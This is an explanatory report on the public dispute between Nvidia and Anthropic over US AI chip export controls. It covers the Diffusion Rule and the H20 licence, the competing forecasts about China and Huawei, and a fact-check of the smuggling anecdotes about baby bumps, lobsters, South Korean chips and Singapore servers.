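# The public dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic over chip export controls and AI risk

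## Who are the two companies, and what rules were they arguing about?

Nvidia and Anthropic are both American companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run advanced AI, and Anthropic builds AI models, which requires very large numbers of such chips. At the end of April 2025, the two began arguing in public about US export controls, the rules that ban sales of listed goods to certain countries and buyers or require a license for them. At first they argued about how smugglers were getting AI chips into China and whether some of the smuggling stories were true. Within months they were also arguing about job losses, the dangers of AI and who should build it.

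### The two companies

Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded Nvidia in California in 1993 to make graphics chips for PC games (WOND Radio, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). In 1999 Nvidia introduced the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which performs many simple calculations at once. This design suits drawing game graphics, and it turned out to suit neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to train AlexNet, a program that recognised what was in a photograph. Its success persuaded Nvidia to move its investment towards AI.

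Games now bring in little of Nvidia's revenue. The company reported $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. When the dispute began, quarterly revenue was less than half that, at $44.1 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025 (Nvidia, 2025). Huang has been Nvidia's chief executive from the start, apart from a short break in November 2026, when he resigned and the company reinstated him.

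Foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia often sells them to other companies rather than directly to the people who end up using them. In its annual report of February 2026, Nvidia lists computer makers, system integrators and distributors among its direct customers. A chip can therefore change hands several times between the factory and the data centre. Diversion (moving chips out of a lawful supply chain towards a buyer who is not allowed to have them) can happen at any of those steps, and Nvidia may never have dealt with the firm responsible.

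Anthropic is much younger than Nvidia. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with colleagues who had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its main product is Claude, a family of language models that people use through a chat application and other businesses build into their software. Anthropic is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that develop the most capable AI models, and it has always presented the safety of those models as central to its purpose. It also takes positions on government policy, including export controls. It has no chip factory, so it must buy or rent its processing power from others.

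### Compute and the chips

People in the industry call that processing power compute, and AI developers need it for both training and inference. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them little by little as the model processes an enormous amount of data. Inference means running the finished model, which requires new calculations for every question a user asks. Training uses compute in huge bursts, while inference uses it for as long as the model has customers.

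According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, OpenAI trained its GPT-4 model on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. US officials writing rules in January 2025 put the frontier higher, at training runs of 10²⁶ operations. An H100, the successor to the A100, performs on the order of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Such a run would therefore keep one H100 busy for about 3,000 years, or 25,000 of them for about a month and a half. These estimates assume that every chip runs at full speed throughout, which never happens in practice.

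The chips are numerous, but each costs tens of thousands of dollars and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. In November 2025, Huang said that GPUs for cloud computing had sold out (Nvidia, 2025). When supply is this short, where the chips go matters to American buyers as well as to China.

Because chips differ a good deal in speed, analysts also use the H100 as a unit of measurement. They convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their processing speed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases its conversion on how many 8-bit operations a chip performs each second. By the figures CSIS uses, one B200, a chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as a little over two H100s.

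A handful of chip names recur throughout the dispute. By the middle of April 2025 their position in China was as follows.

| Chip | What it is | Sale to China by mid-April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100 | Only with a licence, since 2022 |
| H100 | The industry's standard AI chip and unit of comparison | Only with a licence, since 2022 |
| A800 and H800 | Versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia slowed down for China | Only with a licence, since October 2023 |
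| H200 | An H100 with larger and faster memory | Only with a licence |
| Blackwell (B200, GB200, GB300) | The generation that Nvidia launched in 2024 | Only with a licence |
| H20 | A weaker chip that Nvidia designed mainly for China | Free of the licence requirement until 9 April 2025 |

The H20 calculates far more slowly than an H100, so it is a poor choice for training a large model. But it moves data in and out of memory quickly, and memory speed often limits how fast a model can answer questions. People who called the H20 weak and people who called it useful could both be right, depending on whether they meant training a model or running one.

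### The rules, from 2022 to May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. Most histories date the controls to October 2022, when the department restricted all advanced chips with certain characteristics. Nvidia dates them to August of that year, when the government announced licence requirements for its A100 and H100 chips in China (including Hong Kong) and Russia. The October rule applied the same policy more generally.

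The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 with slower connections. In October 2023 the government set new limits on processing performance itself and on "performance density" (roughly, performance per unit of chip area), which meant that the A800 and H800 also needed a licence. The new rule also required licences for sales to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and for sales anywhere to companies whose ultimate parent was in China.

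Nvidia responded with another redesign, the H20, which stayed under the 2023 limits. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or around 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025.

Meanwhile, officials in Washington had begun to worry about chips being diverted through third countries as well as direct sales. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, commonly called the Diffusion Rule. It applied worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers.

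Tier 1 consisted of 18 close allies and partners, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Their companies could install as many chips as they liked at home or in other Tier 1 countries. American companies also had freedom, but to get a general authorisation to build abroad, they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and Tier 1 together, with no more than 7 percent in any single Tier 2 country.

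Tier 2 covered nearly everyone else, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It included India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland, as well as Poland and the Baltic states, which are NATO members. Each country could import up to 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027, which CSIS values at about $1.25 billion. A company that met strict security standards could apply for its own allowance, rising to around 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

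Tier 3 consisted of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The government would refuse licence applications for these countries by default. The rule also restricted exports of advanced models' weights, unless the developer had made them public.

Part of the argument between the two companies was about an exemption that let a buyer in Tier 2 acquire up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence. The buyer had to notify BIS, but the chips did not count towards the national cap. The exemption was meant to spare small customers the paperwork. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's summary of its submission to the government, puts the price of an order that size at roughly $40 million. Fifteen such orders would have matched the number of chips used to train GPT-4, and with a better chip. Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit the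 exemption and wanted the threshold lowered.

However, officials set the allowance in processing performance rather than number of chips, so a threshold that looked loose in January 2025 would have covered fewer chips as the chips improved, even without an amendment. CSIS calculates that 1,700 H100s correspond to about 740 B200s, or fewer than 450 of the later GB300s.

Before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the new Trump administration told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that exporting the H20 to China now required a licence, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The new licensing criteria included memory bandwidth and the speed of connections between chips, the qualities that had made the H20 attractive.

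A licence requirement is not formally a ban, since the government can grant the licence, but Nvidia's accounts show that it treated this one much like a ban. It first expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments, and eventually booked $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, about a tenth of its revenue, and it told investors to expect $8 billion in lost sales the next quarter. Washington later licensed some sales to China, but at the end of April 2025 every Nvidia chip in the table above needed a licence to be exported there.

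The Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the government would withdraw the rule and had told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. Officials objected that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. They promised a replacement, but in February 2026 Nvidia still described its scope and timing as uncertain.

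The rescission removed the caps on Tier 2 and the 1,699-chip exemption that Anthropic had complained about, but it was not a general loosening. The controls on China from 2022 and 2023 stayed in force, as did the month-old requirement for the H20. On the same day, BIS also issued guidance to American companies on protecting their supply chains against diversion. The rule that started the argument was rescinded two weeks after the first exchange, but the number of chips reaching China unlawfully was still disputed.

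### The exchanges in order

- 30 April 2025: Anthropic publishes its position on the Diffusion Rule, including examples of chip smuggling.
- 1 May 2025: Nvidia dismisses those examples as "tall tales".
- Late May 2025: Amodei warns that AI could soon eliminate a large share of entry-level office jobs.
- June 2025: Huang rejects that forecast, along with Amodei's view of how dangerous AI is.
- 30 July 2025: Amodei denies wanting Anthropic to control the AI industry.
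- 1 August 2025: Nvidia replies with a warning about regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves an established company and hinders its rivals.
- September 2025: The argument moves to legislation, chiefly the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to give American buyers first claim on advanced AI chips before sale to countries of concern.
- November 2025: Nvidia announces an investment in Anthropic.
- 3 December 2026: Huang tells the Senate Banking Committee he now believes that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips in them, a reversal of his long-held position, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

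## Why did Anthropic want stricter export controls, and why did Nvidia oppose them?

Both companies told Washington that AI depends on compute and that the United States should stay ahead of China. They disagreed about what would happen if China could not buy American chips. Anthropic expected Chinese developers to fall behind, while Nvidia expected them to turn to Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company that also designs AI chips. Nvidia thought the extra business would make Huawei a competitor in the rest of the world too.

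### How Anthropic came to its position

Around the turn of 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3 and R1, two models that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at what looked like a fraction of the cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because the shortage of chips had pushed Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei drew the opposite conclusion.

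He guessed that the cost of training a model of any given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so on that trend V3 would be three or four times cheaper to train than the American models of a year before. V3 was also weaker than those models, which he estimated would halve the cost again. A training cost eight times lower would therefore have been ordinary progress, and he thought DeepSeek had done no better than that. He also did not expect cheaper training to reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training a better model.

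Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips, and feared that if China had them too, it would put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead. Without China having the chips, the United States and its allies would be ahead for a while, and perhaps for a long time, because AI systems can help build better ones.

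Amodei did not expect the controls to keep every chip out of China. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s) worth about $1 billion. He thought trade on this scale could escape notice, but $10 billion or $100 billion of it would be hard to hide. He would consider the controls a failure if China got millions of chips, but he thought a few tens of thousands proved little either way.

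On 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025) sent the White House a list of policy requests, and the first request on export controls concerned the H20. Anthropic argued that the H20's strength in running models also matters for training. In reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models such as R1, a model writes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones, so a chip that generates text quickly is useful. The government imposed the H20 licence requirement a month later.

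Anthropic was slower to push for the Diffusion Rule. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) quoted Amodei as saying in February that the rule was "of less immediate concern to me". By the end of April, the company was urging the government to keep the rule and not delay any of its deadlines.

### The submission of 29 April 2025

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed sixteen days before exporters had to comply with the rule, presents the full argument in four steps.

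1. AI gets more capable as developers use more compute. Researchers call the regularities behind this scaling laws: a model's performance depends on its size, the amount of data it learns from and the compute that goes into training it.
2. Controls hold China to a fixed level of chip while American chips keep improving. Chip performance doubles about every two years, so the handicap grows. By 2027, Anthropic wrote, training on the older chips could cost ten times as much.
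3. "Powerful AI" may arrive by 2027. Anthropic meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work by themselves for days or weeks and can operate laboratory equipment. It expected the first country to have them to gain "a decisive strategic advantage".
4. The controls therefore do the most good over the next two or three years, and even a short pause would be expensive.

The argument depends almost entirely on the date in its third step, which Anthropic presented as its own estimate. If powerful AI were fifteen years away, Chinese chipmakers would have time to catch up, and a lead of a year or two would matter much less. If it arrives in 2027, almost any long-term harm from the controls seems worth accepting.

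Anthropic also argued that caps on chip exports would help keep AI data centres in the United States. Chips and power equipment were so scarce, it said, that companies could not build on a large scale both there and abroad. It added that foreign governments were offering hundreds of billions of dollars to attract data centres, and that without caps America might lose them as it had lost solar panels, batteries and most chip manufacturing. This would be a reason to limit sales to friendly countries even if none of their chips reached China.

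The company asked for three changes:

- More chips for Tier 2 countries with secure data centres, under agreements with Washington. A country at high risk of smuggling would have to align its export rules with American ones, act against smuggling and remote use of its chips by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.
- A lower limit on purchases without a licence.
- More money for BIS to enforce the rules.

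The March letter had already asked for the agreements against smuggling, the lower limit and the money for BIS. The proposal to allow Tier 2 countries more chips was new and would have loosened the rule for some of them, so Anthropic was not asking for tighter limits on every country.

Anthropic's request about purchases without a licence addressed the risk that smugglers would split large orders among several companies. Its figure of $40 million for 1,700 H100s works out at about $23,500 a chip. At that price, a single order for 10,000 chips would be worth $235 million and need a licence. But the allowance applied to each buyer separately, so a smuggler could have six companies each order 1,667 chips for about $39 million, and BIS would receive six notifications and review none of them. Anthropic warned that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies abroad.

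Anthropic did not propose a figure for the new limit and suggested that the government's End-User Review Committee choose one. If the limit were 500 chips, the same purchase would take twenty companies instead of six. That would make smuggling harder but not prevent it. BIS would still have to notice that the twenty companies were connected, and the requested funding would help it do so.

The loophole looks less important by Amodei's own standard. A smuggler would need almost 600 separate buyers to collect a million chips this way. The exemption could have provided enough chips for one good Chinese laboratory, but hardly the "millions of chips" that he thought would decide the balance of power.

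### Do the submission's numbers hold up?

Anthropic compared how much computing each chip does per unit of electricity to show how far behind China was. One TFLOPS is a trillion calculations a second, here with 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Year | TFLOPS | Watts | TFLOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |
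| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |

The arithmetic is correct. Huawei's 910C delivers half as much computing performance per watt as the GB200, and over the period performance per watt rose by 167 percent for Nvidia's chips and 14 percent for Huawei's. The 14 percent figure may be too low. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an analysis for Epoch AI, list the original Ascend 910 at 256 TFLOPS and 310 watts. With those figures, Huawei's chips improved by about a quarter, still far less than Nvidia's.

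A bigger weakness is that China has plenty of electricity. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a later paper on competition with China, lists "abundant and cheap energy" among the strengths of Chinese AI developers. A country with plenty of power can run less efficient chips if it has enough of them, so the number of chips Huawei can make matters more than their efficiency. The submission's figure for Huawei's production is odd, because Anthropic wrote that the share of Ascend 910B chips without defects stayed at 20 percent from 2020 to 2025, but Blablová and Rahman date that chip to 2022.

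The claim of tenfold training costs has a sound source. Anthropic's footnote gives the wrong title but links to *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), which Paul Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre projected a roughly tenfold cost penalty by 2027 if the controls stayed at the same technical threshold and were "maximally effective". Anthropic left out these conditions, including the second, even though its document spends several pages on how badly the controls leak.

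It also left out what Scharre concluded from the figure. He estimated that better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight or nine months. A little over three halvings cancel out a tenfold handicap, so a country stuck with old chips would reach the same level two to three years later, provided it had access to the better algorithms. That delay would be decisive only if the leader could do something decisive in the meantime, so the argument from the tenfold figure also depends on the forecast for 2027.

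Anthropic took its growth rates from Epoch AI. Since late 2021, American labs had increased their training compute fivefold a year and Chinese labs threefold. If the two sides had started level, the Americans would have been using about six times as much by the spring of 2025. Anthropic's submission presents this as a sign that the controls were working, but Chinese growth slowed in late 2021, before the first chip controls came in August and October 2022. The controls may have kept Chinese growth low, but they cannot have caused the original slowdown.

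Anthropic introduced an error when it summarised its own submission. The submission quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as calling the chip embargo his main constraint and saying that Chinese companies need twice the computing power for the same results, or up to four times when less efficient use of data is included. Anthropic's blog post the next day said that the restrictions required Chinese companies "to use 2-4x more power", which most readers would take to mean electricity. The post also reverses cause and effect, or at least goes beyond the quotation. Liang described labs that got less out of each calculation, partly because of how they used data. A chip shortage hurts an inefficient lab more, but it did not cause the lab to use data badly.

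Anthropic's two accounts of DeepSeek are also hard to reconcile. In April it cited DeepSeek as proof that compute was China's major bottleneck. But in January Amodei had written that DeepSeek was not much more resource-constrained than American labs, and guessed that the big American companies had only two or three times as many chips. He expected the gap to widen with the next generation of data centres, but DeepSeek's record up to then could not confirm that forecast about the controls.

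Anthropic's case against delaying the Diffusion Rule had the weakest support. Anthropic wrote that Chinese firms were stockpiling chips ahead of the rule's 15 May deadline, but cited no source for this. Its examples were purchases of chipmaking equipment in 2023 and $16 billion of orders for the H20 before the licence requirement. The H20 figure is credible, because Nvidia's H20 sales that quarter, the $2.5 billion worth it could not deliver and the orders it had expected for the next quarter add up to about $15 billion. But those were lawful sales to China, and the rule mainly concerned other countries. The orders show that Chinese buyers hurry when they expect a ban, but not that they were stockpiling chips in Malaysia or Singapore that spring.

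### Nvidia's case

Nvidia had opposed the Diffusion Rule since January 2025. In a statement that month, Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. He argued that it would control technology already found in gaming PCs, do nothing for American security and make the United States less competitive. His complaint about gaming PCs overstated the rule's practical reach, since a company in a Tier 2 country could buy almost 1,700 H100s without a licence. His main point was that America stays ahead by selling its technology as widely as possible.

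Huang was in Washington on 30 April, the day Anthropic published its position. He told reporters that the government should help American AI technology spread faster around the world, according to *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports* (King and Hordern, 2025). He said of the competition, "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." He also called Huawei one of the most formidable technology companies in the world, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI* (Cove).

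Three weeks later in Taipei, he went further: "All in all, the export control was a failure" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). He said the controls had cost American companies billions of dollars in sales. Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’* (2025) also quotes him as saying they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to speed up.

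Huang made this argument most fully on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 28 May. (Nvidia's financial years run ahead of the calendar.) "China's AI moves on with or without US chips," he told investors, so the choice was whether it would run on American or Chinese technology. He said American policy assumed that China could not make AI chips, and that this assumption was now clearly wrong. He argued that a ban protects Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor in a market that Nvidia expected to reach nearly $50 billion. They use the money and experience they gain there to improve, then sell abroad.

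This worries Nvidia so much because of software. Developers write programs for its chips with CUDA, a set of tools it has refined since 2007, and switching to another company's chips means redoing much of that work. As more people use CUDA, it gains more tools and fixes and becomes harder to leave. Huawei has a younger equivalent called CANN. If Chinese developers have to use CANN, they will find its faults and help fix them, and Huawei will have a better product to offer in other countries. Huang said that "the platform that wins the AI developers wins AI". He added that half of the world's AI researchers were in China, though he gave no source.

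The companies also disagreed about foreign data centres. Anthropic feared that they would take scarce chips away from the United States, while Huang celebrated new projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as wins for America because they would run on American technology.

The two arguments can both be partly true because they concern different periods. Anthropic expected the controls to bring a benefit within two or three years, while Nvidia feared damage that would build up over perhaps a decade as Huawei improved. Someone who expects powerful AI by 2027 will accept that damage, but Huang will not, because he thinks of AI as infrastructure that countries will be installing for decades.

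### How the predictions have turned out

Huang's remark that China was "very, very close" is the easiest to check, at least for chips. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found some support for it. The best Chinese chip was about a third as fast as the best Western one, up from roughly a tenth in 2018. But Huawei had reportedly made only 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while China legally received around a million Nvidia GPUs. At the Chinese foundry SMIC, fewer than half the chips on its advanced production line worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. More than 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

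China has not caught up since then. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's newest chip is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

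Even that output depends on foreign parts. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and China makes very little of it. Epoch estimates that about a third of Huawei's chips for 2026 use foreign memory that Chinese firms had stockpiled or smuggled, and half use a slower kind. Only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Without another source of this memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huang was right that China can make AI chips, but he overstated how close it was. CSIS's early 2025 judgment that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term still holds.

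Huawei is struggling because the United States and its allies restrict the machines that make advanced chips and, since December 2024, the memory that goes into them. Its struggles are better evidence for those controls than for the limits on selling finished chips that Nvidia opposed. A government could keep the restrictions on machines and memory and still let Nvidia sell to China, so Huawei's weakness does not by itself justify a ban on the H20. But such a ban does leave Chinese developers short of chips, because Huawei cannot make up the difference.

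Nvidia did better at predicting what would happen inside China. It had about 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before the controls, and Huang said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50 percent. Huawei was on course to lead the market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, which is based on Financial Times reporting. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. That money funds a competitor, as Nvidia said it would, though Nvidia's data centre business took in about six times as much in the single quarter it reported in May 2026.

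It is less clear that American policy caused the shift. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, a far better chip than the H20. McGuire opposed the decision in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, arguing that Huawei could not catch up and the controls should stay. If Huang's account were complete, Chinese companies would have gone back to Nvidia. Instead, regulatory delays stalled the shipments while Beijing promoted Chinese companies' hardware. Anthropic made the related point in *2028* that China had launched its big programmes to build a chip industry years before the first controls. Nvidia can still reply that the controls made Beijing more determined, and nobody can know what Beijing would have done since 2022 without them.

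The software argument is harder to judge. DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that the attempt delayed the model and that DeepSeek still served most of its users from Western chips. This supports Anthropic's claim that substitutes were not ready. But Epoch also describes the process Huang warned about, in which controls push more work onto Huawei's chips and the labs doing that work help improve them. Epoch sees only the beginnings of this so far, and considers Huawei's CANN software still years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

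China's share of the world's compute is small, but larger than counts of chips inside its borders suggest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including chips that China made itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, around a seventh of the world total. That includes about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, which the paper warns is the least certain part of its estimate. Without the rented compute, China's share falls to 9 percent, close to Epoch AI's figure.

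Much of that rented compute is in Southeast Asia. The Diffusion Rule would have put most countries there in Tier 2 and capped the chips they could receive. In hindsight, this is probably the best argument for the rule that Anthropic defended, but Anthropic's submission mentions remote use only once, in the terms it proposed for Tier 2 agreements.

By Amodei's test, the controls have partly worked. He had hoped to keep China from getting millions of chips, and it now has between two and three million H100-equivalents, including what it rents. But its chips come from many sources and are spread among many companies, while a single American supplier ships about eight times as much in a year.

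Anthropic's forecast looks weakest on the gap between American and Chinese models. In January 2025 Amodei put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind the American labs. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that American models were "at least several months ahead". The American compute advantage was supposed to compound, but after sixteen months the gap had not visibly widened, and there was no sign of Scharre's lag of two to three years. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the gap had narrowed and that the chip controls were a cautionary tale.

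Even a severe shortage of chips can look like a delay of only months when the leading labs are advancing quickly, as a rough calculation shows. If American labs use five times as much compute each year and get four times as much out of each unit, as Anthropic's and Amodei's figures imply, their effective compute grows about twentyfold a year. A Chinese lab with one-sixth of the compute and equally good methods would then be about seven months behind.

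In *2028*, Anthropic instead attributes the small gap to Chinese labs exploiting loopholes in the controls and to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both happen, but if a wide gap shows that controls work and a narrow one shows that they need to be tighter, no result could count against them. The paper does make one forecast that could prove wrong, which is that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 with tighter controls and action against distillation. If Washington does both and the gap stays at several months, Anthropic will have been wrong about how much compute matters.

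Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that being shut out of China would have "a material adverse impact" on its business. It did lose billions of dollars in sales, but this has not held back its growth or its ability to pay for new chips. Its data centre revenue rose from $39 billion that quarter to $75.2 billion a year later, and Fortune (2026) reported that analysts expected more than $370 billion in total revenue for the year. Winning the entire $50 billion Chinese market would have added about 14 percent to that total.

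The two largest predictions are still unresolved. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by the end of 2027, and events since April 2025 have made that look more plausible. By April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Nvidia's warning that the world might come to run on Chinese technology will take longer to test. As long as Huawei cannot make enough chips for customers in China, it has few to export.

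## Were the smuggling stories that Nvidia called "tall tales" true?

Both stories were true, but neither involved AI chips. A woman tried to carry processors into China under a fake pregnant belly, and two men loaded graphics cards into a car with live lobsters. These were ordinary computer parts, far too slow for the American chip controls to cover. Anthropic also cited much larger cases. One of them, which Nvidia's reply did not mention, is serious evidence that AI servers were being diverted.

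### The exchange

In its submission of 29 April 2025, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had found creative ways around export controls, "including hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs alongside live lobsters". Anthropic repeated this almost word for word in its blog post of 30 April, after first saying that there were documented cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

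Nvidia answered the next day. CNBC's *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling ‘tall tales’* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who said American firms should focus on innovation and stop telling "tall tales" about smugglers hiding "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in fake bellies or among lobsters. The spokesperson added that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", in effect accusing Anthropic of using the rules to beat its competitors.

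Anthropic then told Fortune that it stood by its submission. In its reply, the company called the problem of shell companies and smuggling "well-documented" but did not defend the two stories (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*).

### The baby bump

Chinese customs officers stopped the woman on 25 November 2022 as she crossed from Macau into the mainland city of Zhuhai. Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022), drawing on a customs statement, reports that an officer became suspicious because she said she was five or six months pregnant but looked further along. She was carrying 202 processors and nine smartphones.

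The processors came from Intel, not Nvidia. In *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*, Liu judged from a photograph that they were Alder Lake chips, which were popular for gaming PCs. These are CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run a personal computer, whereas AI developers do nearly all their training on GPUs and similar chips. Anthropic had reason to know that the processors were Intel CPUs, because the headline of the article it cited in a footnote names them.

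Import tax is a more likely motive than export controls. Bloomberg explains that people smuggle iPhones into the mainland because taxes make them more expensive there than in Macau or Hong Kong, and the woman's nine phones were iPhones. Liu also mentions a man whom customs officers caught with 160 Intel processors taped to his body, at the same border crossing according to Digital Trends. They caught him that March, months before the US first restricted AI chip exports.

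### The lobsters

On 28 April 2023, Hong Kong Customs (2023) stopped a private car leaving the city at the Hong Kong end of the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau. The car was supposedly empty, but officers found 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards" in the boot. They valued the load at about HK$600,000 (roughly US$76,000) and arrested the driver and passenger. The suspected offence, carrying goods not listed on a cargo manifest, falls under Hong Kong law, not American export controls.

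Customs did not name the cards, but its photographs show Quadro K2200s, according to HotHardware's *Smuggler Tries Hiding NVIDIA GPUs With Live Lobsters*. The K2200 is an Nvidia card for professional graphics work, released in 2014, with 4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on an H100. HotHardware found used ones on eBay for $45 or less and doubted the customs valuation. PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* also identified the cards as K2200s, but put the price at $160. Even at that price, all 70 cards would have cost $11,200, less than half the price of a single H100 by Anthropic's figures.

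These cards were far too slow to fall under the American controls on AI chips. The October 2022 rule set a speed threshold of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992. A K2200 performs about 1.4 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so it scores about 45, roughly a hundredth of the threshold. A desktop Alder Lake processor also scores far below it. The US government can also ban sales of ordinary goods to companies on its blacklists, but the accounts of the two seizures mention no such buyer.

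### The South Korean chips

Anthropic's next example was what it called a major smuggling operation, in which 53,000 banned American chips worth $12 million went to China through a South Korean company between August 2020 and August 2023. That is about $226 a chip, or a hundredth of the price of an H100. Even the H20 cost about $12,000, by the submission's own 2024 figures.

The average could include a few expensive chips among many cheap ones, but the entire $12 million would have bought only about 510 H100s at $23,500 each. The dates also make AI chips less likely, since the operation began two years before Washington restricted them. For most of the operation, any ban on these goods must have come from some other rule.

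Anthropic did not say what kind of chips they were. The case may well be a real breach of export controls, because governments restrict many kinds of electronics for military reasons. But it is very weak evidence about AI chips, and readers of a document about AI chips could easily assume that the 53,000 were AI chips.

### The Singapore servers

Anthropic wrote that Singaporean prosecutors had alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The sum and the type of hardware are correct, but the prosecutors had not alleged a transfer to DeepSeek.

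The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025) reports that prosecutors told a court on 13 March 2025 that firms in Singapore were accused of fraudulently supplying US servers to Malaysia. The link to DeepSeek, which Anthropic presented as a prosecutor's allegation, came from the local press. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges 3 with fraud linked to movement of Nvidia chips* (2025) attributes it to the broadcaster Channel News Asia, which said it "understood" that the chips were for DeepSeek.

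K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said on 3 March that the servers had come from the United States and gone on to Malaysia, but that investigators did not know whether they had stayed there. The Straits Times' *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025) also reports that he thought they probably contained items under American export controls.

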